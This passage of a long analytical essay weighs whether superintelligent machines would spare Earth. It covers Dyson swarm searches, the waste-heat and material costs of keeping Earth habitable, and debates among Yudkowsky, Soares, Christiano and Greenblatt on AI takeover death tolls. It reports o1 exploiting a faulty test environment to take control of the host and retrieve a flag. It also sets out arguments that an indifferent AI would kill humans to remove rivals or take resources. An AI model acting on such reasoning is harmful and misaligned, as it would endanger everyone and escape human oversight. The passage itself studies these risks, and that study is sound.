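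Hutter doubts that they would be content. In a society of many software minds, those that want more resources will tend to get them and will spread at the expense of the others. Before long, most minds will have the goal of acquiring resources. Schmidhuber makes a similar prediction in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. He expects that people will give AIs many goals, and that physics and the supply of resources will determine which goals help AIs "to multiply and become dominant".

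The process works even if few machines seek more matter at the start. Suppose a thousand groups of machines have equally good computers and equal amounts of matter, and only one group seeks more. If that group doubles its stock every year, after ten years it will have more than all the others put together.

Hutter describes two kinds of society that might avoid this. One has a single powerful government that can quickly stop anybody who breaks the rules, though its citizens would probably lose much of their privacy and freedom. Tipler's objection that orders cannot travel faster than light would matter less within the solar system than in a galactic empire, because a signal takes only a few hours to reach the outer planets. The other society consists of a single mind, with no rivals to outgrow it. Such a mind would still need goals that a fixed stock of matter could satisfy, and it would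 have to prevent new rivals from appearing, including any that humans might build.

So an intelligence explosion could stay inward, but only if the machines had limited goals and something kept the less restrained ones in check. People who argue that the machines would leave usually assume both conditions without defending them.

### Searching for Dyson swarms

If other civilisations have been through a singularity, astronomers might be able to see whether they expanded. A swarm that catches a share γ of a star's light L would produce the dimmed star and the infrared glow that Dyson described:

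visible starlight = (1 − γ)L

infrared glow = γL

In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) carried out one of the largest searches for this combination. They began with about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years and kept about 320,000 that the infrared telescope WISE had clearly detected at two long wavelengths. They compared each with 220,745 models of stars surrounded by partial swarms at 100 to 700 kelvin that caught at least a tenth of the starlight. About 11,000 stars fitted a model well. They then used a neural network to remove stars in glowing dust clouds, discarded faint signals, and checked the remaining images by eye. Seven candidates remained, all of them small, cool stars called M-dwarfs.

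The models that fitted these stars are mathematically identical to models of a thin disc of warm dust. The researchers wrote that brightness measurements alone can hardly prove that a Dyson sphere exists. But such dust discs did not seem to explain the candidates easily, so other astronomers looked for something else in the same part of the sky.

Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, reported radio sources close to three of the seven candidate stars, labelled A, B and G. Sharper radio observations showed that the source near G was a distant galaxy with a huge, active black hole at its centre. Such a galaxy can be so full of dust that it is faint in visible light but very bright in the infrared. WISE could not separate the galaxy from the star, which is only about five arcseconds away in the sky (roughly the width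 of a small coin seen from a kilometre), so the galaxy's heat appeared to come from the star.

Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, examined the other six and three candidates found later. They checked whether the infrared light came from the star's exact position. For B and C it came from elsewhere, and they found a faint object at each of those positions. Candidate A coincides with a radio source that looks like an active galaxy. The evidence for E, F, H and J is ambiguous, and D and I show no clear sign of contamination.

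D and I are still not strong evidence for aliens, because a galaxy almost exactly behind a star would leave no measurable offset. Neither has a radio source, but Ren and colleagues found radio signals from only 12 of 144 known galaxies of this kind. They also cite an estimate that these galaxies are common enough to explain all seven of the original candidates. The James Webb Space Telescope, which takes much sharper infrared images, is now observing A, D and E.

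The wider searches do not rule out large numbers of undetected swarms. An earlier study by Project Hephaistos covered more than 100 million stars and found that, in the most favourable cases, at most about one star in 100,000 could have a partial swarm. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that would still allow a million partial swarms, though the researchers think the true number is probably much lower and may be zero. The 2024 search would also have missed a complete swarm that hid its star, and the coldest layers of a Matrioshka brain.

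### Why silence fits too many stories

Smart offers the inward turn as an answer to the Fermi paradox. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI* contrasts it with the suggestions that other civilisations never existed or that they destroyed themselves. *The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, supports the idea, arguing that we cannot detect advanced aliens because they have transcended.

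The difficulty is that all these explanations predict the same empty sky. Suppose that N civilisations have reached a singularity within our view, and that each had a probability p of expanding visibly. The chance that we would see none of them is:

(1 − p)ᴺ

If there were 1,000 civilisations and each had a 1 per cent chance of expanding, the probability of seeing nothing would be about 0.004 per cent. If each had a 0.01 per cent chance, it would be about 90 per cent. Silence is therefore evidence against a universe full of civilisations that usually expand, but a small number of civilisations would explain it as well as a low chance of expansion.

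An inward civilisation need not be completely invisible. Scientific American's *Social Distancing on a Cosmic Scale* points out that even the most advanced civilisation must produce waste under the laws of thermodynamics. But it could be too faint to find. A machine civilisation using as much power as all the sunlight reaching the Earth would give off about 200 million times less heat than the smallest swarm that Suazo and colleagues modelled around a Sun-like star. An inward explosion could therefore run its course on one planet without showing up in their search.

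Smart's own tests do not solve the problem. If a planet's radio signals stopped, its inhabitants might have transcended, died out or switched to cables. A shortage of living planets in the inner galaxy could mean that civilisations there had transcended, or that life seldom survives in that region.

Extinction caused by AI does not by itself explain why we see no other civilisations, because if machines killed their makers and then expanded, we might see the machines. They would also have to break down, stay small or turn inward. So even if astronomers somehow established that most civilisations turn inward, we would not know whether the machines' makers were still alive. Finding a Dyson swarm would not tell us either, because a swarm with a gap that let sunlight through to one inhabited planet would look almost exactly like a swarm without the gap.

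## What sparing the Earth would cost

A gap for one planet would hardly change the look of a Dyson swarm, because the Earth catches so little of the Sun's light. The planet blocks a disc of radius R, while at the Earth's distance d the light has spread over a whole sphere. The Earth's share is therefore:

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

With R at 6.37 million metres and d at 150 billion, this comes to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one part in 2.2 billion. The Sun emits as much energy in a seventieth of a second as the Earth receives from it in a year. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, takes this fraction as the share of solar energy that a superintelligence would lose by leaving a hole in its swarm to let sunlight reach the Earth.

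The machines would have to give up more than this, because keeping the Earth habitable would also require them to keep their heat away from it, leave its rock alone and, early on, limit what they built here.

### Light for a planet or for people

Keeping people alive takes much less energy than lighting the whole planet. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts. People get that energy from food, and crops store at most about 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, so growing the food takes at least about a hundred times as much energy in sunlight. Carl Shulman, who studies the economics of advanced AI, says in the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* that the brain uses 20 of those 100 watts. Uploaded minds could run on 20 watts each if computers became as efficient as brains.

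| What the energy supports | Watts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth with all its sunlight | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Crops for eight billion people | 8 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Eight billion bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Eight billion uploads | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Leaving a hole in a swarm would give up more sunlight than the first row indicates, because the Sun appears from the Earth as a disc, not a point. If the collectors orbited at Mercury's distance, the hole would need a radius of about 430,000 kilometres for the whole disc to be visible from the Earth. It would take up 14 millionths of the swarm's area and let through 30,000 times the light that reaches the Earth. Most of that light would miss the Earth, though a second set of collectors further out could catch it.

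The hole would also have to follow the Earth. A collector at Mercury's distance overtakes the Earth about every 116 days, and if it passed directly between the Earth and the Sun, it would have to turn edge-on for some seven hours. This would complicate the design but reduce output very little.

### The glow around the gap

Heat is a bigger problem than shade. The infrared glow that Dyson told astronomers to look for would also warm the Earth, and a swarm used for computing would emit it however well it was engineered. According to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), the outer temperature of a shell used this way depends only on the star's luminosity and the shell's radius.

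A formula from Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, gives a rough idea of what this would do to the Earth. They wrote it for heat that a civilisation adds to its planet:

warming = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

Here 288 kelvin is the Earth's average surface temperature, 238 is the sunlight the Earth absorbs in watts per square metre of surface, and Q is the added heat in the same units. Suppose a complete swarm surrounds both the Sun and the Earth, at r times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and all the energy it collects ends up as heat. Its thermal radiation then reaches the Earth from every direction, and Q is about 1,361/r².

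| Distance of the swarm | Warming of the Earth |
|---|---|
| Just outside the Earth's orbit | about 180°C |
| 2.13 times the Earth's distance | 65°C |
| Jupiter's orbit | 14°C |
| 10 times the Earth's distance | 4°C |
| Neptune's orbit | 0.5°C |

These figures leave out climate feedbacks, which would raise them. A complete swarm outside the Earth's orbit would therefore have to be enormous for people to live inside it. A swarm at ten times the Earth's distance from the Sun would have a hundred times the area of one at the Earth's distance, and would need a hundred times the material if the collectors were equally thick.

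*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (2025), by Ian Marius Peters, a solar-energy researcher in Germany, examines whether the solar system has enough material for a sphere of solar cells and whether the Earth would survive it. Peters concluded that only a sphere reaching beyond the Earth's orbit could keep its cells cool enough to work well and still allow life here. But Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports that a complete one would warm the planet by 140°C. The simple formula gives a warming of about 150°C for a sphere just outside the Earth's orbit whose cells turn a quarter of the light into electricity for use elsewhere. According to pv magazine, a quarter is the limit at that distance.

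Peters's compromise is a partial swarm at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would cover 22 per cent of a sphere at that distance and turn 4 per cent of the Sun's output into electricity, roughly 760 billion times what people use now. The Earth would warm by less than 3°C, because most of the sunlight and infrared would escape through the gaps. Even so, he thinks people should learn to control the planet's temperature before they build one.

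In this design, the builders spare the Earth by leaving 78 per cent of the sphere empty, so they give up more than three-quarters of the electricity that a complete sphere of the same cells could produce. A sunshade for the Earth would not allow them to fill the gaps, because the planet also has to lose heat to a cold sky. Inside a complete swarm at Peters's distance, the sky would be at about 270 kelvin, while the Earth now radiates to space at an average of about 255 kelvin, so the Earth would need planet-wide refrigeration.

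A swarm inside the Earth's orbit would leave most of the Earth's sky cold, but a complete swarm at Mercury's distance, with a gap for sunlight, would still send the Earth about as much infrared as it now receives in sunlight. The formula gives a warming of about 70°C. That is probably too high, because the atmosphere would absorb part of the infrared well above the ground, but the warming would almost certainly still be lethal.

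A shade could work here. The glowing swarm would span 45 degrees of the Earth's sky, and the Sun only half a degree. A shade 1.5 million kilometres away, with a hole for the Sun, could block the glow and let the sunlight in. It would need a radius of about 630,000 kilometres and some way of holding its position. Its area would be about 30 millionths of the swarm's.

If a square metre of screen took as many resources to build as a square metre of collector, the gap and the screen together would be equivalent to losing about 44 millionths of the swarm. This is about 100,000 times the Earth's share of the sunlight, but still less than a hundredth of 1 per cent. Solar cells would work badly in a swarm at about 360°C, so it would need other equipment, such as the heat engines that Armstrong and Sandberg allow for. The design affects the size of the loss far more than the Earth's width does.

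### Half the nearby rock

The Earth makes up about 51 per cent of the mass of the four rocky planets but only 0.2 per cent of the mass of all eight planets. If the builders need rock and metal close to the Sun, sparing the Earth halves their supply. If they can use hydrogen, or can reach the heavier elements deep inside the giant planets, they lose very little.

The Earth is also the most expensive of the rocky planets to mine for use in space, because it has the strongest gravity:

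| Body | Mass (Earth = 1) | Energy to lift a kilogram away for good |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 0.012 | 3 megajoules |
| Mercury | 0.055 | 9 megajoules |
| Mars | 0.11 | 13 megajoules |
| Venus | 0.82 | 54 megajoules |
| Earth | 1 | 63 megajoules |
| Jupiter | 318 | about 1,800 megajoules |

Builders who started with the material that is easiest to extract would reach the Earth after the other three rocky planets. This would give the Earth some time but no lasting protection, since a finished swarm could supply enough energy within about a week to take the whole planet apart. Jupiter is much harder to dismantle, requiring about 5,000 megajoules per kilogram to take it apart and rearrange its matter, according to Dyson's figures as reported in Scientific American. Builders in a hurry might therefore prefer the Earth, even though Jupiter is 318 times as massive.

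Collecting sunlight doesn't require the Earth's rock. Peters's partial swarm needs 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about 2 per cent of the Earth's mass, to make a layer a fifth of a millimetre thick. A complete sphere at the same distance would need about 6 × 10²³ kilograms. Venus alone should have roughly that much silicon if its composition is like the Earth's. Thinner cells or mirrors would need far less material.

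If the builders want computers, though, and more solid matter always means more computing, they would never have enough rock, and sparing the Earth would be a serious loss because it holds half the nearby supply. They could get much of the same benefit from the giant planets, but later and with more effort.

### What a year's delay loses

Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, a civilisation that delays setting out permanently loses the chance to reach some galaxies each year. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal sent from the Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach places now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. He calls everything within that distance the affectable universe, which contains less than 5 per cent of the galaxies we can see.

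*A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) puts the radius at 16.6 billion light-years and treats it as a travel budget. Any process that takes time uses up the distance light could have covered meanwhile, so waiting a year shortens the radius by one light-year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, which makes the proportional loss three times as large:

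3 × 1 / 16,600,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is about one part in 5.5 billion, close to the one in five billion that Ord (2020) gives in *The Precipice* for each year's delay. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* reaches a similar figure by reasoning that the universe has lasted some 10 billion years, so one would not expect a single year to destroy more than about one part in 10 billion of its value.

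The affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, so three or four, with hundreds of billions of stars, become unreachable each year. This loss is large in absolute terms but small as a fraction of the total, and how much it matters depends on which measure one uses. The fraction would be even smaller if the expansion of the universe turned out not to keep accelerating.

Probe speed matters much more than an early launch. According to *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours*, probes could reach 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light and about 760 million at the 80 per cent that Armstrong and Sandberg assume. A civilisation that delayed launch by a century to make that improvement would reach more than six times as many galaxies, though the delay would put about one part in 55 million of them out of reach.

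Sparing the Earth and keeping it lit would cause almost no delay once a swarm existed. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm needs six hours to power its probes. Giving up the Earth's share of the light would add about ten microseconds, and including the gap and the screen would bring the delay to about a second. Any significant delay has to come from the years before the swarm, when the machines still depend on the Earth.

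### The waste-heat limit

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, so an economy that keeps growing on Earth will eventually overheat the planet, even if it emits no greenhouse gases. The waste-heat limit is the power use at which waste heat makes the climate dangerous for people. That limit is still some way off. Balbi and Lingam put present waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over the planet, while the greenhouse gases people have added trap 2.7.

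Heat equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would be 2.4 watts per square metre, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts in all. That is about 60 times present energy use, or six doublings. The formula gives a warming of 0.7°C, but the actual warming would be greater, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and sea. Climate scientists expect a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds just under 4 watts per square metre, to warm the planet eventually by about 3°C. At the same rate, 2.4 watts per square metre would warm it by about 2°C.

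Balbi and Lingam checked their formula against an earlier climate simulation of waste heat over the continental United States and western Europe. For the same 1.2 watts per square metre, the formula gives 0.36°C and the simulation 0.44 to 0.54°C, so it errs on the low side. They also collected estimates of how much warming would be disastrous:

| Warming | Expected effect | Doublings of energy use, without feedbacks | With feedbacks |
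|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 9 | about 7½ |
| 12°C | Large regions too hot for humans and most other mammals | 10 | about 8½ |
| 42°C | The planet starts losing its water to space | 12 | fewer than 12 |

The feedbacks greatly affect the temperature, but they bring each danger forward by only one or two doublings of energy use. Balbi and Lingam consider slow growth and find that an energy supply growing by 1 per cent a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. If energy use doubled every year, as it might in Binder's automated economy, it would reach the 1 per cent mark in six years and the 12°C level less than three years later. The oceans would delay the warming by years at the surface and much longer at depth, so the worst of it would come after the machines were already running. Waste heat would stop when the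 machines did, unlike carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries.

### Why the source of power matters

Fission and fusion reactors add heat to the Earth by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei. Power from space adds heat too. If mirrors or microwave beams deliver sunlight that would have missed the Earth, every watt they bring ends up as an extra watt of heat.

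Solar panels on the ground use light that was already arriving, most of which would have become heat anyway. They warm the planet only where they absorb light that the ground used to reflect. If the ground reflects a share a of the sunlight and the panels reflect a share b and turn a share e into electricity, then:

extra heat per watt of electricity = (a − b) / e

A solar panel that reflects 10 per cent of sunlight and converts 25 per cent to electricity adds 0.2 watts of heat per watt of electricity on dark land that reflects 15 per cent. On bright desert that reflects 35 per cent, it adds a full watt. A typical nuclear plant adds about three, because it converts only a third of its heat to electricity. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar power for computing "thermodynamically safe" because it only redirects existing flows of heat. That is nearly true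 for panels on dark land but wrong for those on bright desert.

Ground solar would run short of land before its heat became the limit. At 0.2 watts of added heat per watt of output, the panels could produce about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts before the added heat reached the 1 per cent mark. But sunlight at ground level averages some 185 watts per square metre, so the panels would have to cover nearly 90 per cent of the world's land, and people would starve for lack of farmland before they covered that much.

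Shulman gives a more generous estimate of what the Earth could support. He suggests that harvesting 5 or 10 per cent of incoming sunlight would give everybody about a million watts, enough to run 50,000 artificial minds as efficient as a human brain. For eight billion people, that is 8 × 10¹⁵ watts. Panels that converted 25 per cent of the light would need more than the whole land surface, and even much more efficient ones would leave little room for farms or forests unless they floated on the sea. If nuclear power or beams from space supplied the energy instead, the formula gives about 5°C of warming, which feedbacks could raise to 13°C or more.

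People could offset some of the heat by shading the planet. Blocking 1 per cent of the sunlight would take a screen in space of at least 1.3 million square kilometres, and would leave slightly less light for crops and solar panels. Moving the machines into space would be simpler. Shulman thinks the heat limit would push industry off the Earth, since computers can work in orbit and send back their results.

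The waste-heat limit applies to living things, however. Machines could keep working on a planet far too hot for people, so they would not need to leave when people needed them to. Sparing the Earth would therefore also require them to limit their waste heat for the sake of living things.

### Early and late

At the start of an industrial explosion, the Earth is the only industrial base. The machines use the same power stations, mines and ports as people, so leaving people everything they now use would mean leaving them nearly the whole economy. Each time total energy use doubles, the share needed to sustain present human use halves. After six doublings it is less than 2 per cent, and with a full Dyson swarm it is negligible.

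The delay can be estimated too. Suppose machines that spared people stopped at the 1 per cent mark, while machines that did not went on for another four doublings before moving to space. The second group would start its expansion with 16 times as much industry. If growth then continued at the same pace, the first group would stay four doublings behind, or four years at one doubling a year. A four-year delay would lose about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the affectable universe, not much more than the Earth's share of the sunlight.

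Even this may be too high, because the machines could start work on Mercury before industry on Earth reaches the limit. Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury project starts with three gigawatts, a 400,000th of the power at the 1 per cent mark. Once machines could build a self-sufficient factory there, it could multiply while industry on Earth stayed well within the limit.

Restraint early on would delay a builder with no competitors by a few years. In a close race, a group that held back for four doublings would face rivals with 16 times its industry, and could lose everything those rivals reached first, which might be the whole future.

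Keeping people in artificial habitats would use far less material than keeping the planet. Suppose each person had a tenth of a hectare, with ten tonnes of shielding per square metre, about the weight of the air above each square metre of the Earth. Habitats for eight billion people would then weigh 8 × 10¹⁶ kilograms, a 75-millionth of the Earth's mass, and the asteroid belt could supply that many times over. Uploads would need even less. If a mature machine civilisation considered only the resources required, it would choose to keep a human remnant, the fourth outcome on the scale, over a living planet.

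This less demanding option would not be available at first. At today's rate of material extraction, the habitats would take about 800 years to build. After ten doublings they would take less than a year, but if all that growth had happened on Earth using nuclear power, the planet would already be on course for at least 12°C of warming. To finish in time, the builders would have to start while the habitats still required many years' worth of material extraction.

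## Whether a superintelligence would spare us

Once machines had most of their industry in space, keeping people alive would take a tiny share of their resources, but they would still need a motive to do it. Some writers on AI risk expect a superintelligence to be indifferent to people and therefore to kill them. Others think that, with so little to give up, even the slightest concern for people or worry about consequences would be enough for it to spare them.

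### An AI with no feelings about people

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks an AI indifferent to people would kill everyone in the course of its other work. He recalls that burning the living things on a square metre of ground yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. An AI that burned them could think a little faster and launch its probes a little sooner.

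People often object that the Sun and the asteroids offer far more resources than the Earth. Soares answers that the AI can use both. It will collect the energy in a forest if doing so yields more energy than it uses, however much is available elsewhere. And if it encloses the Sun without leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, it will kill people even if it never touches the planet.

How much the AI would gain from burning living things for energy depends on when it did so. All living things together hold roughly 2 × 10²² joules, about 30 years of present human energy use, which could be very valuable to a young machine economy. A finished Dyson swarm would collect as much in 50 microseconds. Soares's argument still applies to a gain that small if the AI has no reason at all to refrain, but any reason that outweighed the gain would be enough to save the forests.

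Soares also argues that people would be a threat to a superintelligence, because they could build another one that might be able to fight it. He thinks killing people would be easier for it than watching them all forever or protecting every machine against whatever they built next.

Carl Shulman replied in the comments on Soares's essay that several superintelligent guards for each person would use few resources compared with those of a mature machine economy. If everybody had ten guards and each used a hundred times the power of a human brain, the guards would need 1.6 × 10¹⁴ watts. This supports his claim, since it is less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. But it is also eight times the power humanity uses today, so an AI that had only just taken over could not run that many guards.

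Another reader thought the AI could just wreck the world's computers and chip factories, because eight billion people without technology could not build a rival. But most people depend on that technology for food, so most would die anyway. The danger from rivals is therefore greatest just after a takeover, when the AI is weakest and has the fewest gentle ways to stop them.

### Seventy-seven dollars

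In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77.18 of the roughly $170 billion held by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. The two fractions are the same, and Arnault will not send a stranger that much just because he would hardly miss it.

Yudkowsky meant this to refute one claim, that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is large. He agrees that Arnault could spend $77 on anything he liked, but then his liking it would explain the purchase far better than his wealth would. If Arnault gave money away at random, he would be unlikely to fund any particular thing, because he could make only about 2.2 billion gifts of that size and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that did care about people would not need a large solar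 system to spare them, since a fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could keep everyone alive.

The price in this comparison is too low because it leaves out the screen against the swarm's heat. Arnault would pay about $7.5 million for the gap and the screen together.

Readers objected that Arnault was a poor example. He has given about $100 million to charity, so it would have been right to predict that such a rich man would spare something for the less fortunate. Another reader pointed out that people would be asking to keep something they already had, which is easier to grant than a request for a gift. Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction.

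These objections show that rich people usually care a little about many things. They don't refute Yudkowsky's narrow claim, because Arnault gives to causes that matter to him, and the dispute is about whether people would matter to a superintelligence.

### Why some machine would want all the light

An easily satisfied AI might leave most of the Sun's light unused. Yudkowsky does not expect every superintelligence to be like that, because AI companies train their systems to persist. His example is o1, a model that OpenAI tested in 2024 by asking it to break into a program on another computer and retrieve hidden text. The program had failed to start because of a fault in the test, which should have made the task impossible. The model scanned the network and found that a second fault gave it control over the machine that ran the test. It then retrieved the text by starting a new copy of the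 program with an instruction to print it.

OpenAI trained o1 by rewarding chains of reasoning that led to correct answers, which taught the model to notice its mistakes, go back and try other approaches. Yudkowsky thinks that training on harder problems will produce still more tenacity, since an AI that gives up easily will not cure cancer. He compares such an AI to the chess program Stockfish, which has no emotions but fights for every pawn because it searches for winning positions. A programmer could make a version that gave away pawns once a win was certain, but this would take extra work.

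Market competition would also work against AIs that want little. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods, ran on one small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another, and if OpenAI stopped, a competitor would continue.

Yudkowsky also argues that an AI with a limited goal might build a successor without limits, because a successor that never stops working is a convenient way to achieve that goal. He adds that if training gives an AI a hundred strange desires, only one of them needs to be insatiable for the AI to have a use for all the available energy.

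The example of o1 supports only the first part of this argument. The model tried very hard to get the flag, but it did not then look for more flags. A machine can pursue a modest goal relentlessly and stop when it has achieved it. The prediction that somebody will eventually build an insatiable AI is more convincing, because only one of many systems has to be insatiable. But that AI could enclose the Sun only if the other AIs did not stop it, and some of them might have the goal of keeping people alive.

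### What trade guarantees

People might hope to buy their sunlight by working for the machines. Economists since David Ricardo, in the early nineteenth century, have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this law of comparative advantage with two imaginary countries that eat hotdogs in buns:

| | Time to make 10 hotdogs | Time to make 15 buns |
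|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. If each works alone, Freedonia needs 18 hours for the hotdogs and 8 for the buns, or 26 in all. Sylvania needs 30 hours for the hotdogs and 20 for the buns, or 50 in all.

Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but in the time it takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2¼ buns and Sylvania only 1½. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns for each hotdog it makes, and both countries gain if it trades hotdogs for Freedonia's buns at any rate between 1½ and 2¼ buns per hotdog.

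Suppose they agree on two buns per hotdog. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, which takes 16 + 9 = 25 hours. Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns, which takes 45 hours. Freedonia then trades Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Both countries have what they wanted, and Freedonia has saved one hour and Sylvania five.

Now suppose that Freedonia becomes a thousand times faster at everything. The same exchange still saves Sylvania five hours, but it saves Freedonia only 3.6 seconds. If arranging the deal takes Freedonia four seconds, it will not bother. And if Freedonia has a use for Sylvania's fields, it gives up only 3.6 seconds of saved work by seizing them.

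Ricardo's law takes for granted that the Sylvanians stay alive and keep their land whether they trade or not. A selfish machine that could take the land would leave them there only if:

w + k > s

Here w is the machine's profit from trading with people, k is what it would cost to remove them, and s is what it could make from the resources they live on. Comparative advantage gives a reason to think that w is above zero, but we can't infer the size of s from it. The size of k depends on how well people could defend themselves and on whether laws still bound the machines.

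For sunlight, s would be large. The crops that feed one person need about 10,000 watts of it. Solar panels that converted a quarter of this light into electricity could run 125 artificial minds as efficient as a human brain. To earn their food in open competition, a person would have to produce more than 125 such minds could by working day and night.

Horses are the usual precedent. They could still do useful work after the car arrived, but often not enough to pay for their hay, and their numbers fell dramatically. Soares observes that the remaining horses are here because some people like them. He expects a capable AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

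People might have something to sell that a machine could not make for itself, such as knowledge of how humans live and think. But a machine could get much of this knowledge by scanning people's brains, which it would need to do only once, and the scanning might destroy the brains.

### A very small kindness

If trade can't be relied on, people's survival depends on what the machines care about. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, challenged Soares on this in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. Christiano thought an AI takeover had roughly a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. He objected to writers who treated those deaths as nearly certain, and said Soares had not even explained why the chance should be as high as 50 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

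Christiano estimated that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay the machines by about a month, which would put about one part in 66 billion of the reachable universe beyond them. If these estimates are right, even a slight preference for or against people would matter more than the resources. Soares's arguments about energy would then be irrelevant, and the debate should be about what AIs are likely to prefer.

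A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100, and people spend far more than that on all sorts of things, including protecting nature and honouring gods. Christiano expects AIs to have similarly messy preferences. An AI would have dealt with people throughout its development, and he knows of no plausible account of its psychology that would make anyone confident it did not care about them at all.

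Shulman agreed with Christiano's comment "approximately in full". He added that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. Writers who predict certain death without good grounds would therefore be misleading them, like climate campaigners who claimed that missing the next emissions target would soon kill everyone.

Soares answered that his essay was only about a completely indifferent AI. He thought it moderately likely that a real AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he doubted that this would help actual humans.

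Christiano's argument is most persuasive for a single AI, or a united group of them, that has already won. He thinks people are more likely to die before that. AIs at war with one another might strip the Earth because a few days' lead could decide the war, even if those days meant nothing to machine civilisation as a whole. A weak AI might kill people to carry out a threat, or because it had no other way to be safe from them. An AI might also have a specific goal that people obstructed, such as turning the Earth into a huge data centre. Christiano considers each of these more likely than death from pure indifference.

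### Guessing the death toll

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, tried to quantify this in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized almost all power, so his figures don't estimate how likely a takeover is.

| Cause of death | Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|
| Industrial growth that makes the Earth uninhabitable | 25 per cent chance that a large share of people die, including a 15 per cent chance of extinction |
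| AIs that want people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 8 per cent chance that many die, including a 4 per cent chance of extinction |
| The takeover itself | A quarter of people die on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction |

Combining these, he estimates the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he estimates that about 35 per cent of people die on average. The expected death toll is therefore about half of everyone alive.

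The first row depends on Christiano's argument. Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 15 per cent chance that such a motive would be too weak. It could be too weak if the AIs were in a hurry, were racing one another, or never got round to such a minor task. The chance that the motive exists and is strong enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 per cent. He adds a little because the AIs might not want rapid growth.

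Greenblatt relies more on an AI's trade with distant civilisations than on its kindness. A civilisation that valued human survival might reward an AI for having spared its makers. The two might meet in space, or they might engage in acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want because each predicts that the other will do the same. In a later comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spare people at only about 35 per cent. He put the chance that trade would motivate them at about 75 per cent, provided that AIs take acausal trade seriously and nobody offers them more for a different outcome. By then he had also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill most people, to about 35 per cent.

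A reader of the Redwood Research version accepted the argument's structure but put the chance of even a little caring at 10 to 15 per cent at most. That reader thought there was about a 1 per cent chance that an AI's own preferences would save people, and that distant humans or aliens would seldom care about our particular species. The gap between 85 per cent and 15 per cent comes almost entirely from different intuitions about minds nobody has observed. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. He also thinks the exact figure should hardly affect what people do now, because a takeover would disempower humanity even if everyone survived.

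### Caring too little

An AI might care about people, but not enough to spend the resources needed to keep them alive. Once machines were taking the Earth apart, people could no longer rely on it for air, food and shelter, and someone would have to make them. An AI willing to spend a dollar on each person would let everyone die if keeping each of them alive cost two dollars.

A tiny fraction of a superintelligence's resources can also be a great deal in absolute terms, since a billionth of the reachable universe is about 20 galaxies. One critic of Greenblatt's notes compared the AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. Although the shopper likes apples, they spend the whole fruit budget on peaches rather than setting aside 1 per cent for apples.

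Greenblatt replied that he had a different kind of caring in mind, and a little algebra shows how much depends on this. Let c be the fraction of its resources that an AI must give up to spare people, and W the value it places on all its resources. An AI that sets a fixed value v on human survival spares people if:

v > cW

An AI that is willing to devote a fixed share α of whatever it has to people spares them if:

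α > c

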